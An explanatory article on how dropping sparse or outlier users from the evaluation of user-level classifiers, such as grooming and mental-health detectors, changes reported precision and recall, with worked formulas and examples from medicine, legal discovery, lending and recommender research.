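# Excluding Outliers and Users with Little Data from Classifier Evaluation: Effects on Reported Accuracy and on the People Left Out

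## How classifiers of users are scored, and where users drop out

A user-level classifier is a program that labels a person or an account based on accumulated activity, whereas an ordinary content filter judges one message at a time. Platforms use user-level classifiers to look for adults grooming children, abusive accounts and users under a minimum age, and researchers have built them to detect depression and suicide risk from people's posts. The builders usually report how often the program labels people correctly, and many calculate this after excluding users with too little data or unusual data. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. In 47 of them, researchers classified people rather than single posts, and in 28 they dropped data that fell below a minimum amount of content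 or engagement.

Sentinel, which the games platform Roblox has used since late 2024 to find possible grooming in its chat, is a good example of a classifier that takes one user's messages and either flags the user or doesn't. Roblox (2025) described the steps when it released the code. The software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages of similar meaning close together. It then measures how near the message is to examples of ordinary chat and to about 13,000 snippets from conversations in which moderators had found clear child-endangerment violations. A message nearer to the snippets gets a higher risk score. Groomers surround the telling messages with harmless ones, which would hide them in an average, so Sentinel instead computes the skewness of a user's scores, which measures how far a few high values stretch the distribution to one side. If the skew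 is strong, the user is flagged for review by a human analyst.

A user's history may hold three messages or ten thousand. Some users have few messages because they joined recently, mostly read, talk by voice, or returned under a new account after a ban. *Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* (2025) covers 667,825 Reddit users who had posted in parenting forums. The median number of posts per user was 13 and the mean was 66, with a range of 1 to 703,500.

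A single alarming message produces much less skewness in a short history than in a long one. If one of n messages is alarming and the others are identical, the unadjusted formula gives a skewness of (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which is 0.7 for three messages, 2.7 for ten and 9.8 for a hundred. The documentation of Roblox's *Sentinel* describes skewness as resistant to differences in message count, yet the default setting has a minimum of ten scores. The documentation's worked example has five messages, but it does not explain what a user with fewer than ten scores receives.

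### The measures

To score a classifier, its builders take users for whom they already know the right answer and split them into a training set and a test set. They fit the classifier on the first and test it on the second. All of one person's messages should go in the same set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a medical study that had observations of the same patients in both sets, so its claim about new patients was based on tests with patients already used in training.

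Suppose a test set of 10,000 users contains 100 groomers, and the classifier flags 160 people. "Positive" means that a user belongs to the class sought, here the groomers. (Roblox's announcement has it the other way round: the store of benign chat is the "positive index".)

| | Groomers | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 160 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,820 (true negatives) | 9,840 |
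| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged users who truly belong to the class sought: 80/160, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of users truly in the class whom the classifier flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): here 0.62.
- The false positive rate is the share of users outside the class whom the classifier flags: 80/9,900, or 0.8%.
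- The base rate is the share of a population that truly belongs to the class: 100/10,000, or 1%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all users whom the classifier gets right, is nearly useless here. It is 99% for this classifier, and exactly 99% for a program that never flags anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan list the use of plain accuracy among the common faults in published work on rare classes.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. If a population has 10 groomers in 10,000 users, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate flags 8 groomers and about 81 other people, so precision falls from 50% to 9%. An exclusion that removes a larger share of harmless users than of harmful ones raises both the base rate and precision.

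Precision and recall cannot be calculated from counts of successes alone. Roblox credits Sentinel with helping to produce about 1,200 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, and with 35% of the cases it detected in that time. Calculating precision would also require the number of users Sentinel flagged, and calculating recall would require the number of groomers nobody caught.

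### Where users drop out

The target population is everyone to whom the classifier will be applied, or for whom its builders claim accuracy. The tested population is everyone who remains in the test set. An exclusion rule is a written or coded condition that removes users from the training data, the test data or both, dividing people into kept users and excluded users. But many people are left out before anyone writes a rule. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) notes that much of the research on detecting groomers uses one shared collection of chats, PAN. Whoever assembled PAN therefore made the first selection for all of that research.

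*Exploring meaning in life from social network content in the sleep scenario*, a study of users of the Chinese platform Weibo, gives a count at each step.

| Step | Users left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 923 | |
| Completed the questionnaire | 448 | 475 |
| Had more than 10 original posts and was not a marketing account | 409 | 39 |
| Passed the attention check and gave no patterned answers | 315 | 94 |
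| Remained after the cleaning of posts | 289 | 26 |

Three quarters of the users who were lost were lost at the questionnaire. Without a person's answers, researchers have no label to check a prediction against. The volunteers had also come through a recruitment platform and a forum topic called "Questionnaire", so the sample included few Weibo users who dislike surveys to begin with.

Missing labels are harder to notice when researchers infer labels from posts. In 17 of the studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, people entered the positive class by disclosing a condition, often with a phrase like "I was diagnosed with", so anyone who was ill but didn't disclose it was left out of that class. Worse, 22 studies treated people who hadn't disclosed a condition as healthy controls. If one of these people is ill and the classifier flags them, the correct flag counts as a false positive.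 Researchers may also exclude borderline cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a critique of an autism study that did this. Such cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so the reported performance was probably too high.

Minimum-activity rules then remove sparse users, those whose recorded activity falls below a stated minimum. Who counts as sparse depends on which activity the researchers measure. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) requires at least 20 tweets that pass a filter for symptom language, so a person with ten thousand tweets is still a sparse user if fewer than 20 of them pass. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) averages each user's first k posts and, for every value of k, drops users with fewer than k posts. The tested group therefore shrinks as k grows, and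 a better score at a higher k may come from having more evidence about each person or from testing different people.

Bot removal usually excludes the most active users. *Topical alignment in online social systems* (2017), which measured shared interests on Twitter and did not build a harm detector, removed accounts averaging more than 400 tweets a day because a person could not normally produce that many. The study started with a million users and kept the 774,596 who had used a hashtag. The bot rule and another rule about topics reduced the number to 608,899, and the study called this remaining group the "Population".

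Outlier users are people whose recorded features lie far from those of most others, according to a stated rule. *Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* excludes users with more than about 3,550 posts, which is the mean plus three standard deviations. This removed 684 users, or 0.1% of the total, and 21% of all posts. Whether such a loss matters depends on what the classifier is for. *Mining and analysing online social networks* cites a finding that twelve accounts had shared 65% of the anti-vaccine misinformation on social media during the covid-19 pandemic. Excluding the most extreme accounts could therefore leave most of the misinformation out of a detector's evaluation.

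The last users drop out while the system is running. Roblox says that a single suspicious message is not enough to send a user to human review, so a person who writes one and then moves to another app is not reviewed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the age of the account, the usual hours of activity and usage over time. When the information is incomplete, the user gets the more restricted experience, which an adult can undo by proving their age with a selfie. This is a default decision, meaning what a system does with a user it does not score. The system can treat the person as safe, treat them as harmful or send them to another process. Coverage is the share of the target population that the classifier scores.

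### Why researchers exclude

The most common argument for excluding users with little data is that their features are unstable. *Digital Stylometry* (2016), which matched people's Twitter accounts to their Facebook accounts, discarded users with fewer than 20 posts on either site because scarce data could not support a reliable model of behavior. A small sample can indeed misrepresent a person. If one in ten of a person's messages is suspicious, and the messages are independent, a sample of three will contain no suspicious message 73% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of fifty.

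Another reason for a minimum is to reduce noise. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) credits its minimum of 50 posts, together with text cleaning, with removing gibberish and irregular users. Other papers use the minimum to define who counts as a user. *Finding Influential Users in Social Media Using Association Rule Learning* (2016) excludes people with fewer than five comments as occasional visitors to a Facebook page. That is reasonable in a study of influence but would be a strange choice in a search for predators, because they may well be occasional visitors.

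Excluding the most active users saves more computation than excluding users with little data, who have few messages to process. In the parenting-forum data, 684 very active accounts made up a fifth of the processing. Some exclusion rules are carried over from earlier work. For example, *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024) kept a monthly-activity filter from an earlier study of the same Reddit ban.

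### Before the split, or on one side of it

Researchers can remove users before they split the data into training and test sets, or afterwards from only one of the two sets, and a reader needs to know which they did.

Removing users before the data is split into training and test sets changes both sets. If the score then rises, the classifier may have improved or the test may have become easier, and readers can't tell which from a single score. The excluded users are in neither set, so the evaluation produces no results for them.

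If users are removed only from training, the test users stay the same, so any difference in score from a classifier trained on everyone comes from what the classifier learned. Roblox's Sentinel has a similar setup. Roblox drew its examples of benign chat from users with a clean record and consistent, long-term engagement, but Sentinel also analyzes newcomers' chat. Testing it on newcomers could show whether it rates their harmless messages as riskier because it lacks similar examples. If users are removed only from testing, the classifier stays the same, so any change in the score comes from who is left in the test. Researchers can report these two effects separately if they ran the classifier both ways.

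Removing users before the data are split into training and test sets causes another, usually smaller, problem. A cut-off calculated over all users, such as the mean plus three standard deviations, depends partly on the test users. Kapoor and Narayanan classify pre-processing training and test data together as a form of leakage, in which information from the test data influences how the model is built.

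### Whom the number describes

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, asks researchers to name the population their claim is about and the list from which they drew their sample, and to justify treating the sample as representative. If they exclude outliers or keep only certain subsets, their claim should be about the subset that remains. In an example from the checklist, how predictable the spread of a social media post appeared to be depended heavily on how popular a post had to be to enter the data.

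Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Social Data*, define external validity as the extent to which findings generalize to other situations. Excluding data does not always reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filtering out survey answers from bots can bring a dataset closer to the population a study is meant to represent. The same filter is harder to defend when a platform will run the classifier on every account, because the classifier will then flag bots and the evaluation will not have counted those flags.

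Interpreting a reported precision or recall therefore requires knowing which users the researchers tested and which users the classifier will be applied to. If a platform served the parenting-forum users described above and its engineers tested the classifier only on those with at least 20 posts, the score would leave out at least half of the platform's users.

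## Calculating what an exclusion does to precision and recall

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, of whom 500 are harmful. An exclusion rule, such as a minimum number of messages, removes 4,000 users, 150 of them harmful. Among the remaining 6,000, the classifier flags 400 users, 280 of them correctly. Its builders report a precision of 280/400, or 0.70, and a recall of 280/350, or 0.80. Both figures are correct for the remaining users, but precision and recall for all 10,000 depend on what the platform does with the 4,000 it excluded.

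### The mixing formulas

Recall over everyone is the number of harmful users flagged in both groups, divided by the number of harmful users in both groups. The classifier flags (recall on kept users) × 350 harmful people in one group and (recall on excluded users) × 150 in the other. Dividing the sum by 500 gives:

recall over everyone = (1 − q) × recall on kept users + q × recall on excluded users

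Here q is the share of harmful users who were excluded, 150/500 or 0.30. It is easy to confuse with the share of all users who were excluded, which is 0.40. Papers that give either number usually give the second, which isn't enough to calculate recall. If harmful users abandon their accounts quickly, a rule that removes 40% of all users might remove 70% of the harmful ones.

If the platform treats excluded users as safe, it catches none of the 150, and recall over everyone is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. Even a perfect classifier could not raise recall above 0.70, because 30% of the harmful users are excluded.

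Lawyers have argued about the same calculation for years, because they often filter documents by keyword before running a classifier on those that remain. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, point out that the recalls of successive steps multiply. If the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the classifier finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what it finds, the whole process has a recall of 42%. They accuse vendors of reporting only the classifier's recall.

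Precision also mixes, but with different weights. It is a share of flags, so each group counts in proportion to the flags that fall on it:

precision over everyone = (1 − s) × precision on kept users + s × precision on excluded users

where s is the share of all flags that fall on excluded users. If the platform treats the excluded as safe, s is zero and precision stays at 0.70. Suppose it scores them instead, and the classifier makes 200 more flags, of which 60 are correct and 140 wrong. Recall on the excluded users is then 60/150, or 0.40, and precision is 60/200, or 0.30. A third of all flags now fall on them, so precision over everyone is 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.30, or 0.57.

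| What happens to the 4,000 excluded users | Correct flags | All flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 280 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Treated as safe | 280 | 400 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Scored by the classifier | 340 | 600 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| All flagged | 430 | 4,400 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

F1 is a poor guide to whether the platform should score the excluded users or treat them as safe, because it is 0.62 either way. Scoring them catches 60 more harmful people but wrongly flags 140 more harmless ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to.

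Medical researchers face the same choice when something interferes with a test. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical study of CT scans for lung cancer in which some patients cough during the scan. The scan detects 12 of 16 cancers in patients who don't cough and 16 of 24 in those who do, so recall is 75% excluding the coughers and 70% including them. If doctors count every cougher as positive, recall rises to 90%, but the share of healthy people correctly cleared falls from 90% to 69%. If they count every cougher as negative, recall falls to 30%. Fierenz and colleagues treat each of these as the accuracy of a different procedure, and recommend choosing one before the study starts, according to how doctors will use the test.

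A harsher option is to count every case without a usable result as an error, whatever its true class. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, a test of ChatGPT on 300 masses, the main analysis treated inconclusive answers this way, and a second analysis left them out. In the platform example, this method would count all 150 harmful excluded users as missed and all 3,850 harmless ones as wrongly flagged, giving a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.07. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, note that the method gives a lower bound on accuracy but a badly biased estimate. The method is useful when nobody has yet decided what the system will do with people it can't score. Once there is a default decision, the formulas can use its actual results.

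### The effect of the base rate

An exclusion can raise precision even if the classifier works equally well on everyone. In a population with base rate π, the share of people who are harmful and flagged is π × recall, and the share who are harmless and flagged is (1 − π) × false positive rate. Therefore:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The base rate is 5.8% among the kept users and 3.75% among the excluded. The false positive rate on kept users is 120/5,650, or 2.1%. If the classifier had the same recall and false positive rate on the excluded users, it would flag 120 of their 150 harmful members and about 82 of the 3,850 harmless ones, and precision over everyone would be 0.66. Excluding a group with a lower base rate would therefore raise precision from 0.66 to 0.70 even if the classifier worked equally well on both groups. Precision over everyone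 is actually 0.57 because the classifier is worse on the excluded users, with a recall of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 3.6%.

In this example the base rate changes little. In research on rare harms it may change enormously, because researchers often keep every positive case they can find and only a sample of the negatives. Here is what happens to precision if recall stays at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 2.1%:

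| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 |

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends recalculating precision and F1 for the real base rate, and plotting precision over a range of base rates if the real one is uncertain. This correction matters less for papers that report a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging changes. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the base rate doesn't affect this curve. A classifier can therefore have a good ROC curve even when the base rate is so low that nearly all its flags are wrong.

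People who use a detector can rarely check the formula against real data, because they usually can't tell which detections are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case in finance where they could. Their detector treated sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures as signs of official economic announcements, and they checked its detections against the official calendar. Precision was 1.00 on the US central bank's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement; 0.91 on first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report; and 0.18 on a set of business days, about 10% of which had an inflation report.

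Averaging the first two results would have predicted a precision of 0.955 on the third set. The formula gave 0.177, and the measured precision was 0.183. This comparison slightly favors the formula, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on each set of dates, which was 90% on the first set but only about 66% on the third. With 90% recall, the formula would have given about 0.23, still far closer than 0.955. The first set also illustrates that a test with almost no negatives can reveal little about false positives. The detector's false positive rate was 36%, but the central bank's dates included no false dates for it to accept.

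The change in recall between sets of dates is a reason to be careful about using the formula after an exclusion. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate itself, but they do depend on what the harmful and harmless people in a population are like. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a medical test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower recall, and fewer false positives among healthy people, where the disease is rarer. An exclusion rule based on activity is likely to cause a larger difference, because it sorts people by how much evidence the classifier has about them. The base-rate formula can correct for a test set with too many harmful users of the same kind, but not predict how well the classifier will work on people with three messages.

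### When excluding people lowers the score

Rearranging the mixing formula shows how far the reported recall is from recall over everyone:

recall on kept users − recall over everyone = q × (recall on kept users − recall on excluded users)

The classifier's recall on excluded users is 0.40, so the difference is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.12. If recall is the same in both groups, the exclusion doesn't change reported recall, however many people it removes. If recall is higher among the excluded, reported recall is too low. The same holds for precision, with s in place of q.

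Excluded cases can easily be simpler to classify than those kept. Suppose the rule had removed extremely active accounts, and the 150 harmful ones were crude spammers. If the classifier would have caught 144 of them and wrongly flagged only six harmless accounts, its recall over everyone would be 0.85 and its precision 0.77, both better than the builders reported. But a rule that removes ambiguous cases tends to raise both scores. Stahlmann and colleagues describe this as the usual danger of dropping patients with intermediate test results, since those who remain are more clearly ill or healthy.

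An exclusion may also improve one measure and worsen another. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 agree to a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of the 40 have cancer. If the researchers leave out everyone without a biopsy, the scan's recall is 50/55, or 91%, and its false positive rate is 25/60, or 42%.

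If the people who had biopsies were typical of others with the same scan result, there would be about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. Recall would be 57% and the false positive rate 9%. The exclusion therefore made the scan look much better at finding cancer and much worse at clearing healthy people. Precision is 67% in both calculations, because the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A platform whose moderators mostly check flagged accounts will have the same problem. It can measure precision quite well, but will greatly overestimate recall if it uses only the accounts that were checked.

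### When the excluded users have no labels

Often nobody knows which excluded users are harmful. But the platform knows how it treats them, so it can calculate the highest and lowest precision and recall consistent with what it knows.

If it treats all 4,000 as safe, and h of them are harmful, recall is 280/(350 + h). Precision stays at 0.70 whatever h is. With no information about h, it could be anything from zero to 4,000, so recall could be anything from 0.80 to 0.06. The reported recall is therefore the best case, and is correct only if the rule removed no harmful users.

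This range is too wide to be very useful, and more data on the kept users won't narrow it. For a yes-or-no label, the gap between the lowest and highest possible base rates equals the share of people without a label. In the example that share is 40%, so the base rate over everyone could be anywhere from 3.5% to 43.5%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that such bounds are the best available without further information or assumptions.

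The most reliable way to learn more is to label a random sample of the excluded users. Suppose moderators investigate 200 of them and find six harmful. At 95% confidence, the harmful share is then roughly 1% to 6%, or 40 to 240 of the 4,000 excluded users. Recall therefore lies between 280/590 and 280/390, or 0.47 and 0.72. If moderators investigate 1,000 and find 30 harmful, the range for recall narrows to about 0.54 to 0.65. This assumes that moderators can recognize a harmful user from the little data that led to the exclusion. If they can't, they need other evidence, such as later reports about the same person.

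In lawsuits this is called an elusion test, which the law firm Sidley describes as reviewing a random sample of the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers had judged irrelevant. The results are easy to misread, as a case about Biomet's hip implants shows. *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, records that Biomet used keywords to exclude 15.6 million of its 19.5 million documents before running a classifier. It had handed over 2.5 million documents, but the plaintiffs thought the number should be closer to 10 million. Sampling suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant, and the judge concluded that searching them would turn up a comparatively modest number of relevant documents.

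But only 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection was relevant. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculates that the keywords kept between 22% and 82% of the relevant documents. A classifier with 75% recall would reduce that to between 16.5% and 61.5%. Backstop sold a competing service and emphasized the low end, which requires both sampling estimates to be off in the least favorable directions. The midpoints of the two estimates give about 61% for the keywords and 46% after the classifier. The loss is still large, although about 99% of the excluded documents were irrelevant. Likewise, only 3.75% of the platform's excluded users are harmful, yet they make up 30% of all its harmful users.

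If the platform scores the excluded users, precision becomes uncertain too. The classifier flags 200 of them, and without labels, anywhere from none to all of these flags could be correct. Precision over everyone is then between 280/600 and 480/600, or 0.47 and 0.80. Checking the 200 flagged accounts removes this uncertainty. If 60 of the flags are correct, for example, precision is 0.57. The check still leaves some uncertainty about recall. The group contains at least the 60 harmful users already found and at most 240, so recall is between 0.58 and 0.83. To narrow that range, moderators have to check users the classifier did not flag. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) gives a more general way to calculate such bounds for precision, recall and F1.

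Another option is to assume that excluded users are not too different from kept ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies outcomes known only for a selected group, such as people who received loans, sets a limit called Γ on how much the odds can differ. A simple version for the platform would assume that an excluded user's odds of being harmful are between half and twice a kept user's, which is a Γ of 2. The excluded users would then include about 120 to 440 harmful ones, and recall would be between 0.60 and 0.35 if the platform treated all excluded users as safe. The choice of Γ is a judgment that can't be checked against the kept users' data. The method is most useful for finding how different the excluded users would have to be before the classifier became unacceptable.

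Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so they usually test their scoring models on people they accepted. Some have tried to fill in the missing labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender in Spain that also approved 1,967 applications without scoring them. In that group, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of applicants accepted in the normal way.

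Their method gives each rejected applicant a probability of default from an earlier model, draws random labels with those probabilities, calculates the score, and averages it over many repetitions. Estimates based only on accepted applicants were off from the true area under the ROC curve by about 0.12, and the new method reduced the error to 0.01. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the wider population did not improve the estimate of this measure. The method may work less well for users excluded for having little data, because the platform has little information from which to estimate their probabilities. The lender had 2,409 pieces of information about every applicant, including those it rejected.

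### Separating a better model from an easier test

A team whose score rises after it adds an exclusion rule can find out why if the excluded users have labels. It can train one classifier on everyone and another on only the kept users, then test each on both groups. The figures below are invented, but the bottom row continues the platform example. Each classifier uses a threshold at which it flags 600 of the 10,000 users.

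| Recall | Tested on everyone | Tested on kept users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Trained on kept users | 0.68 | 0.80 |

A paper that compared its results before and after adding the rule would report that recall rose from 0.72 to 0.80. But when both classifiers are tested on all users, the rule lowers recall from 0.72 to 0.68, because the second classifier has learned less about sparse users. On kept users, the second classifier is only slightly better, at 0.80 against 0.78, so most of the apparent improvement came from the easier test. If the platform will apply the classifier only to kept users and has another way of handling the rest, that small gain is real and the second classifier is the better choice.

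If the team applies the rule only after the split, the experiment needs just two training runs, because the kept test users are a subset of all the test users. The rule in the example removes 40% of the training data, and a classifier may get worse because it has fewer people to learn from. To measure how much of the change is due to this, it is also worth training a third classifier on as many randomly selected users as the rule keeps.

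Kozodoi and colleagues simulated lending to measure how excluding rejected applicants affects both testing and training. They compared bad rates, meaning the share of bad borrowers among the applicants whom the model rated safest. A model trained on accepted applicants had a bad rate of 1.4% when tested on other accepted applicants, but 21% on the full population. Testing only on accepted applicants therefore understated the bad rate by almost 20 percentage points, while training only on them, rather than on everyone, raised it by about 6. The simulated lender accepted only 15% of applicants and chose them by predicted risk, so the gap between the two tests is probably larger than a minimum-activity rule would produce. Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, used a similar design for recommender systems and found that much of the advantage from removing inactive users disappeared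 when the test included them.

The comparison also requires enough harmful users among the excluded. If a fifth of the platform's users are in the test set, only about 30 of them are both harmful and excluded. If the classifier catches 12 of those 30, its recall for them is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59. Recall over everyone could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.74, even if recall for kept users were known exactly. The difference between 0.72 and 0.68 in the table would be too small to detect in one such test, so the team would have to repeat the experiment over several splits or find more labeled cases among the people it had planned to exclude.

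## Setting a minimum amount of data per user

The minimums mentioned so far range from five comments to 50 posts. Round numbers like these may be sensible, but their effect depends on the classifier and on how much data a platform's users have, so a team needs to test several minimums on its own users before choosing one.

Two plots are enough for a first look. One shows how well the classifier works on users with different amounts of data. The other shows coverage at each possible minimum, both for all users and for harmful users alone. Suppose that the platform in the previous section excluded its 4,000 users for having fewer than ten messages. Divided more finely, its (invented) results might look like this:

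| Messages | Users | Harmful users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 2,500 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 9 | 1,500 | 80 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 10 to 29 | 2,500 | 130 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 30 or more | 3,500 | 220 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

If the platform treats everyone below the minimum as safe, the same figures give the following:

| Minimum | Coverage of all users | Coverage of harmful users | Recall on kept users | Recall over everyone | Precision |
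|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 35% | 44% | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

A team that looked only at precision and recall on kept users would choose a minimum of 30 messages and miss almost two thirds of the harmful users. It is more useful to compare the correct flags lost with the wrong flags avoided at each increase. Requiring three messages loses 14 correct flags and avoids 80 wrong ones, which is probably worthwhile. Going from three to ten loses another 46 correct flags and avoids only 60 wrong ones, which is not worthwhile if a flag leads to a quick check by a moderator. For automatic bans, flags are wrong too often even with a minimum of 30 messages.

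The team should choose the minimum using validation data, which comes from labeled users it keeps out of both training and the final test. If it chooses the minimum that gives the best result on the test users, part of the improvement will be luck.

There are two ways to draw the first plot. One is to group users by how much data they have, as in the table above. This shows how well the classifier does on real users with little data, but those users may also differ from heavy users in other ways. The other is to take users with long histories and hide all but their first n messages. Every point on the curve then covers the same people, so any change comes from the amount of data, but the curve doesn't measure how well the classifier does on people who never write much.

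It helps to plot the detection rate both for users who sent few messages and for long-term users judged on only their first few. Suppose the classifier catches 75% of long-term groomers from their first five messages, but only 40% of groomers who sent five messages in total. Then a shortage of messages isn't the main problem, and training on more users with few messages might help more than excluding them.

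### Minimums in recommender research

Much of the research on minimums comes from recommender systems, programs that use people's earlier choices to predict which films, products or places they will like. Researchers in this field call removing inactive users "pruning". *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024. Setting a minimum amount of data per user was the most common change made to the records of people's choices, accounting for 28% of all changes counted. In 39% of the papers, the researchers either did not describe how they prepared these records or only cited earlier work.

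Many researchers also download datasets that someone else has already pruned. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, counted both kinds of pruning in 88 papers from the field's main conference. Researchers used already pruned data in 40% of the papers, pruned data themselves in 15%, and did at least one of these in 48%. One person did the count quickly, and Beel and Brunel call the figures rough.

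The most popular dataset, MovieLens, contains film ratings from a website, and most versions leave out anyone who rated fewer than 20 films. Joseph Konstan, one of its founders, gave Beel and Brunel two reasons. Researchers need enough ratings from each person to use some for training and others for testing, and people's first ratings depended on which films the site showed to newcomers. The first reason doesn't apply to a user-level classifier, because all of one person's messages should go in the same set. The second might apply, for example if a platform prompts new members to introduce themselves.

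Researchers often set a minimum for items as well as users, and the order in which they apply the two can change which users remain. Removing rarely rated films can push a user below the minimum, and removing that user can push another film below it. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) applied a minimum of five to users and items in both orders, and the number of users left in one Amazon dataset differed by about 22,000. It recommends repeating both filters until all remaining users and items meet the minimum. Mancino and colleagues found hardly any papers that reported doing this. Researchers evaluating a classifier can easily make a similar mistake by counting a user's posts before deleting duplicates or foreign-language posts. They should count only the posts that the classifier will receive.

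To test the effect of the usual MovieLens minimum of 20 ratings per user, Beel and Brunel ran six algorithms on data from 70,807 users in the one version that includes everybody. Users with fewer than 20 ratings made up 42% of the sample but had given only 5% of the ratings. The algorithms predicted their ratings less accurately, with a root mean square error of 1.03, compared with 0.84 for everyone else. This measure is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual rating, with extra weight on large misses. The error was 1.07 for users with fewer than ten ratings and 0.82 for those with 500 or more.

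Yet leaving out the 42% of users lowered the overall error by only about 2%, from 0.86 to 0.84, because every rating counted equally and these users had given so few. If the two groups were weighted by number of users, the overall error would be about 0.92, which is more relevant to someone building a user-level classifier, where each person counts once. The exclusion did not change which algorithms performed best.

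### Five datasets and five minimums

Winter extended this work in a bachelor's thesis, with five datasets, eleven algorithms and minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions. The datasets cover films on MovieLens, businesses on Yelp, CDs and toys on Amazon, and visits to places on Gowalla, a location-sharing network. Where the data were ratings, Winter kept only those of four stars or more, then drew a random sample of three million interactions from each dataset. The share of users left at each minimum was:

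| Minimum | Gowalla | MovieLens | Amazon CDs | Amazon toys | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 59% | 30% | 15% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 35% | 15% | 7% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 14% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5% | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

A minimum that removes few users on one platform can remove nearly all of them on another. A researcher who checks only how much data remains might not notice the loss. For example, a minimum of 20 interactions per user removed 85% of MovieLens users but kept 61% of the interactions.

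Sampling explains most of the difference between the MovieLens column and the result from Beel and Brunel, who kept 58% of users at a minimum of 20 ratings. Winter sampled individual interactions, which reduced the average from 102 ratings per user to 11 interactions and put many people with far more than 20 ratings below the minimum. Beel and Brunel's sample still had about 98 ratings per user. A team that wants a smaller dataset for testing a minimum should sample whole users rather than individual messages.

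A high minimum may also leave too little data for testing. *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems*, a 2025 thesis, started with seven datasets, but only four had enough data left after a minimum of 30 was applied to users and items. It therefore compares minimums of 10 and 30 on only those four.

Winter trained the algorithms on 80% of each user's interactions and tested them on the rest. The main measure, nDCG@10, scores a list of ten recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when items the user chose are near the top. When Winter removed users below the minimum from both the training and test data, the traditional algorithms did better at high minimums. At a minimum of 100, one of them, Implicit MF, scored 96% higher than with no minimum, and User KNN, which recommends what similar people chose, scored 70% higher. At the more usual minimums of 5 and 10, the traditional algorithms'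 scores changed by at most 13%, and some fell.

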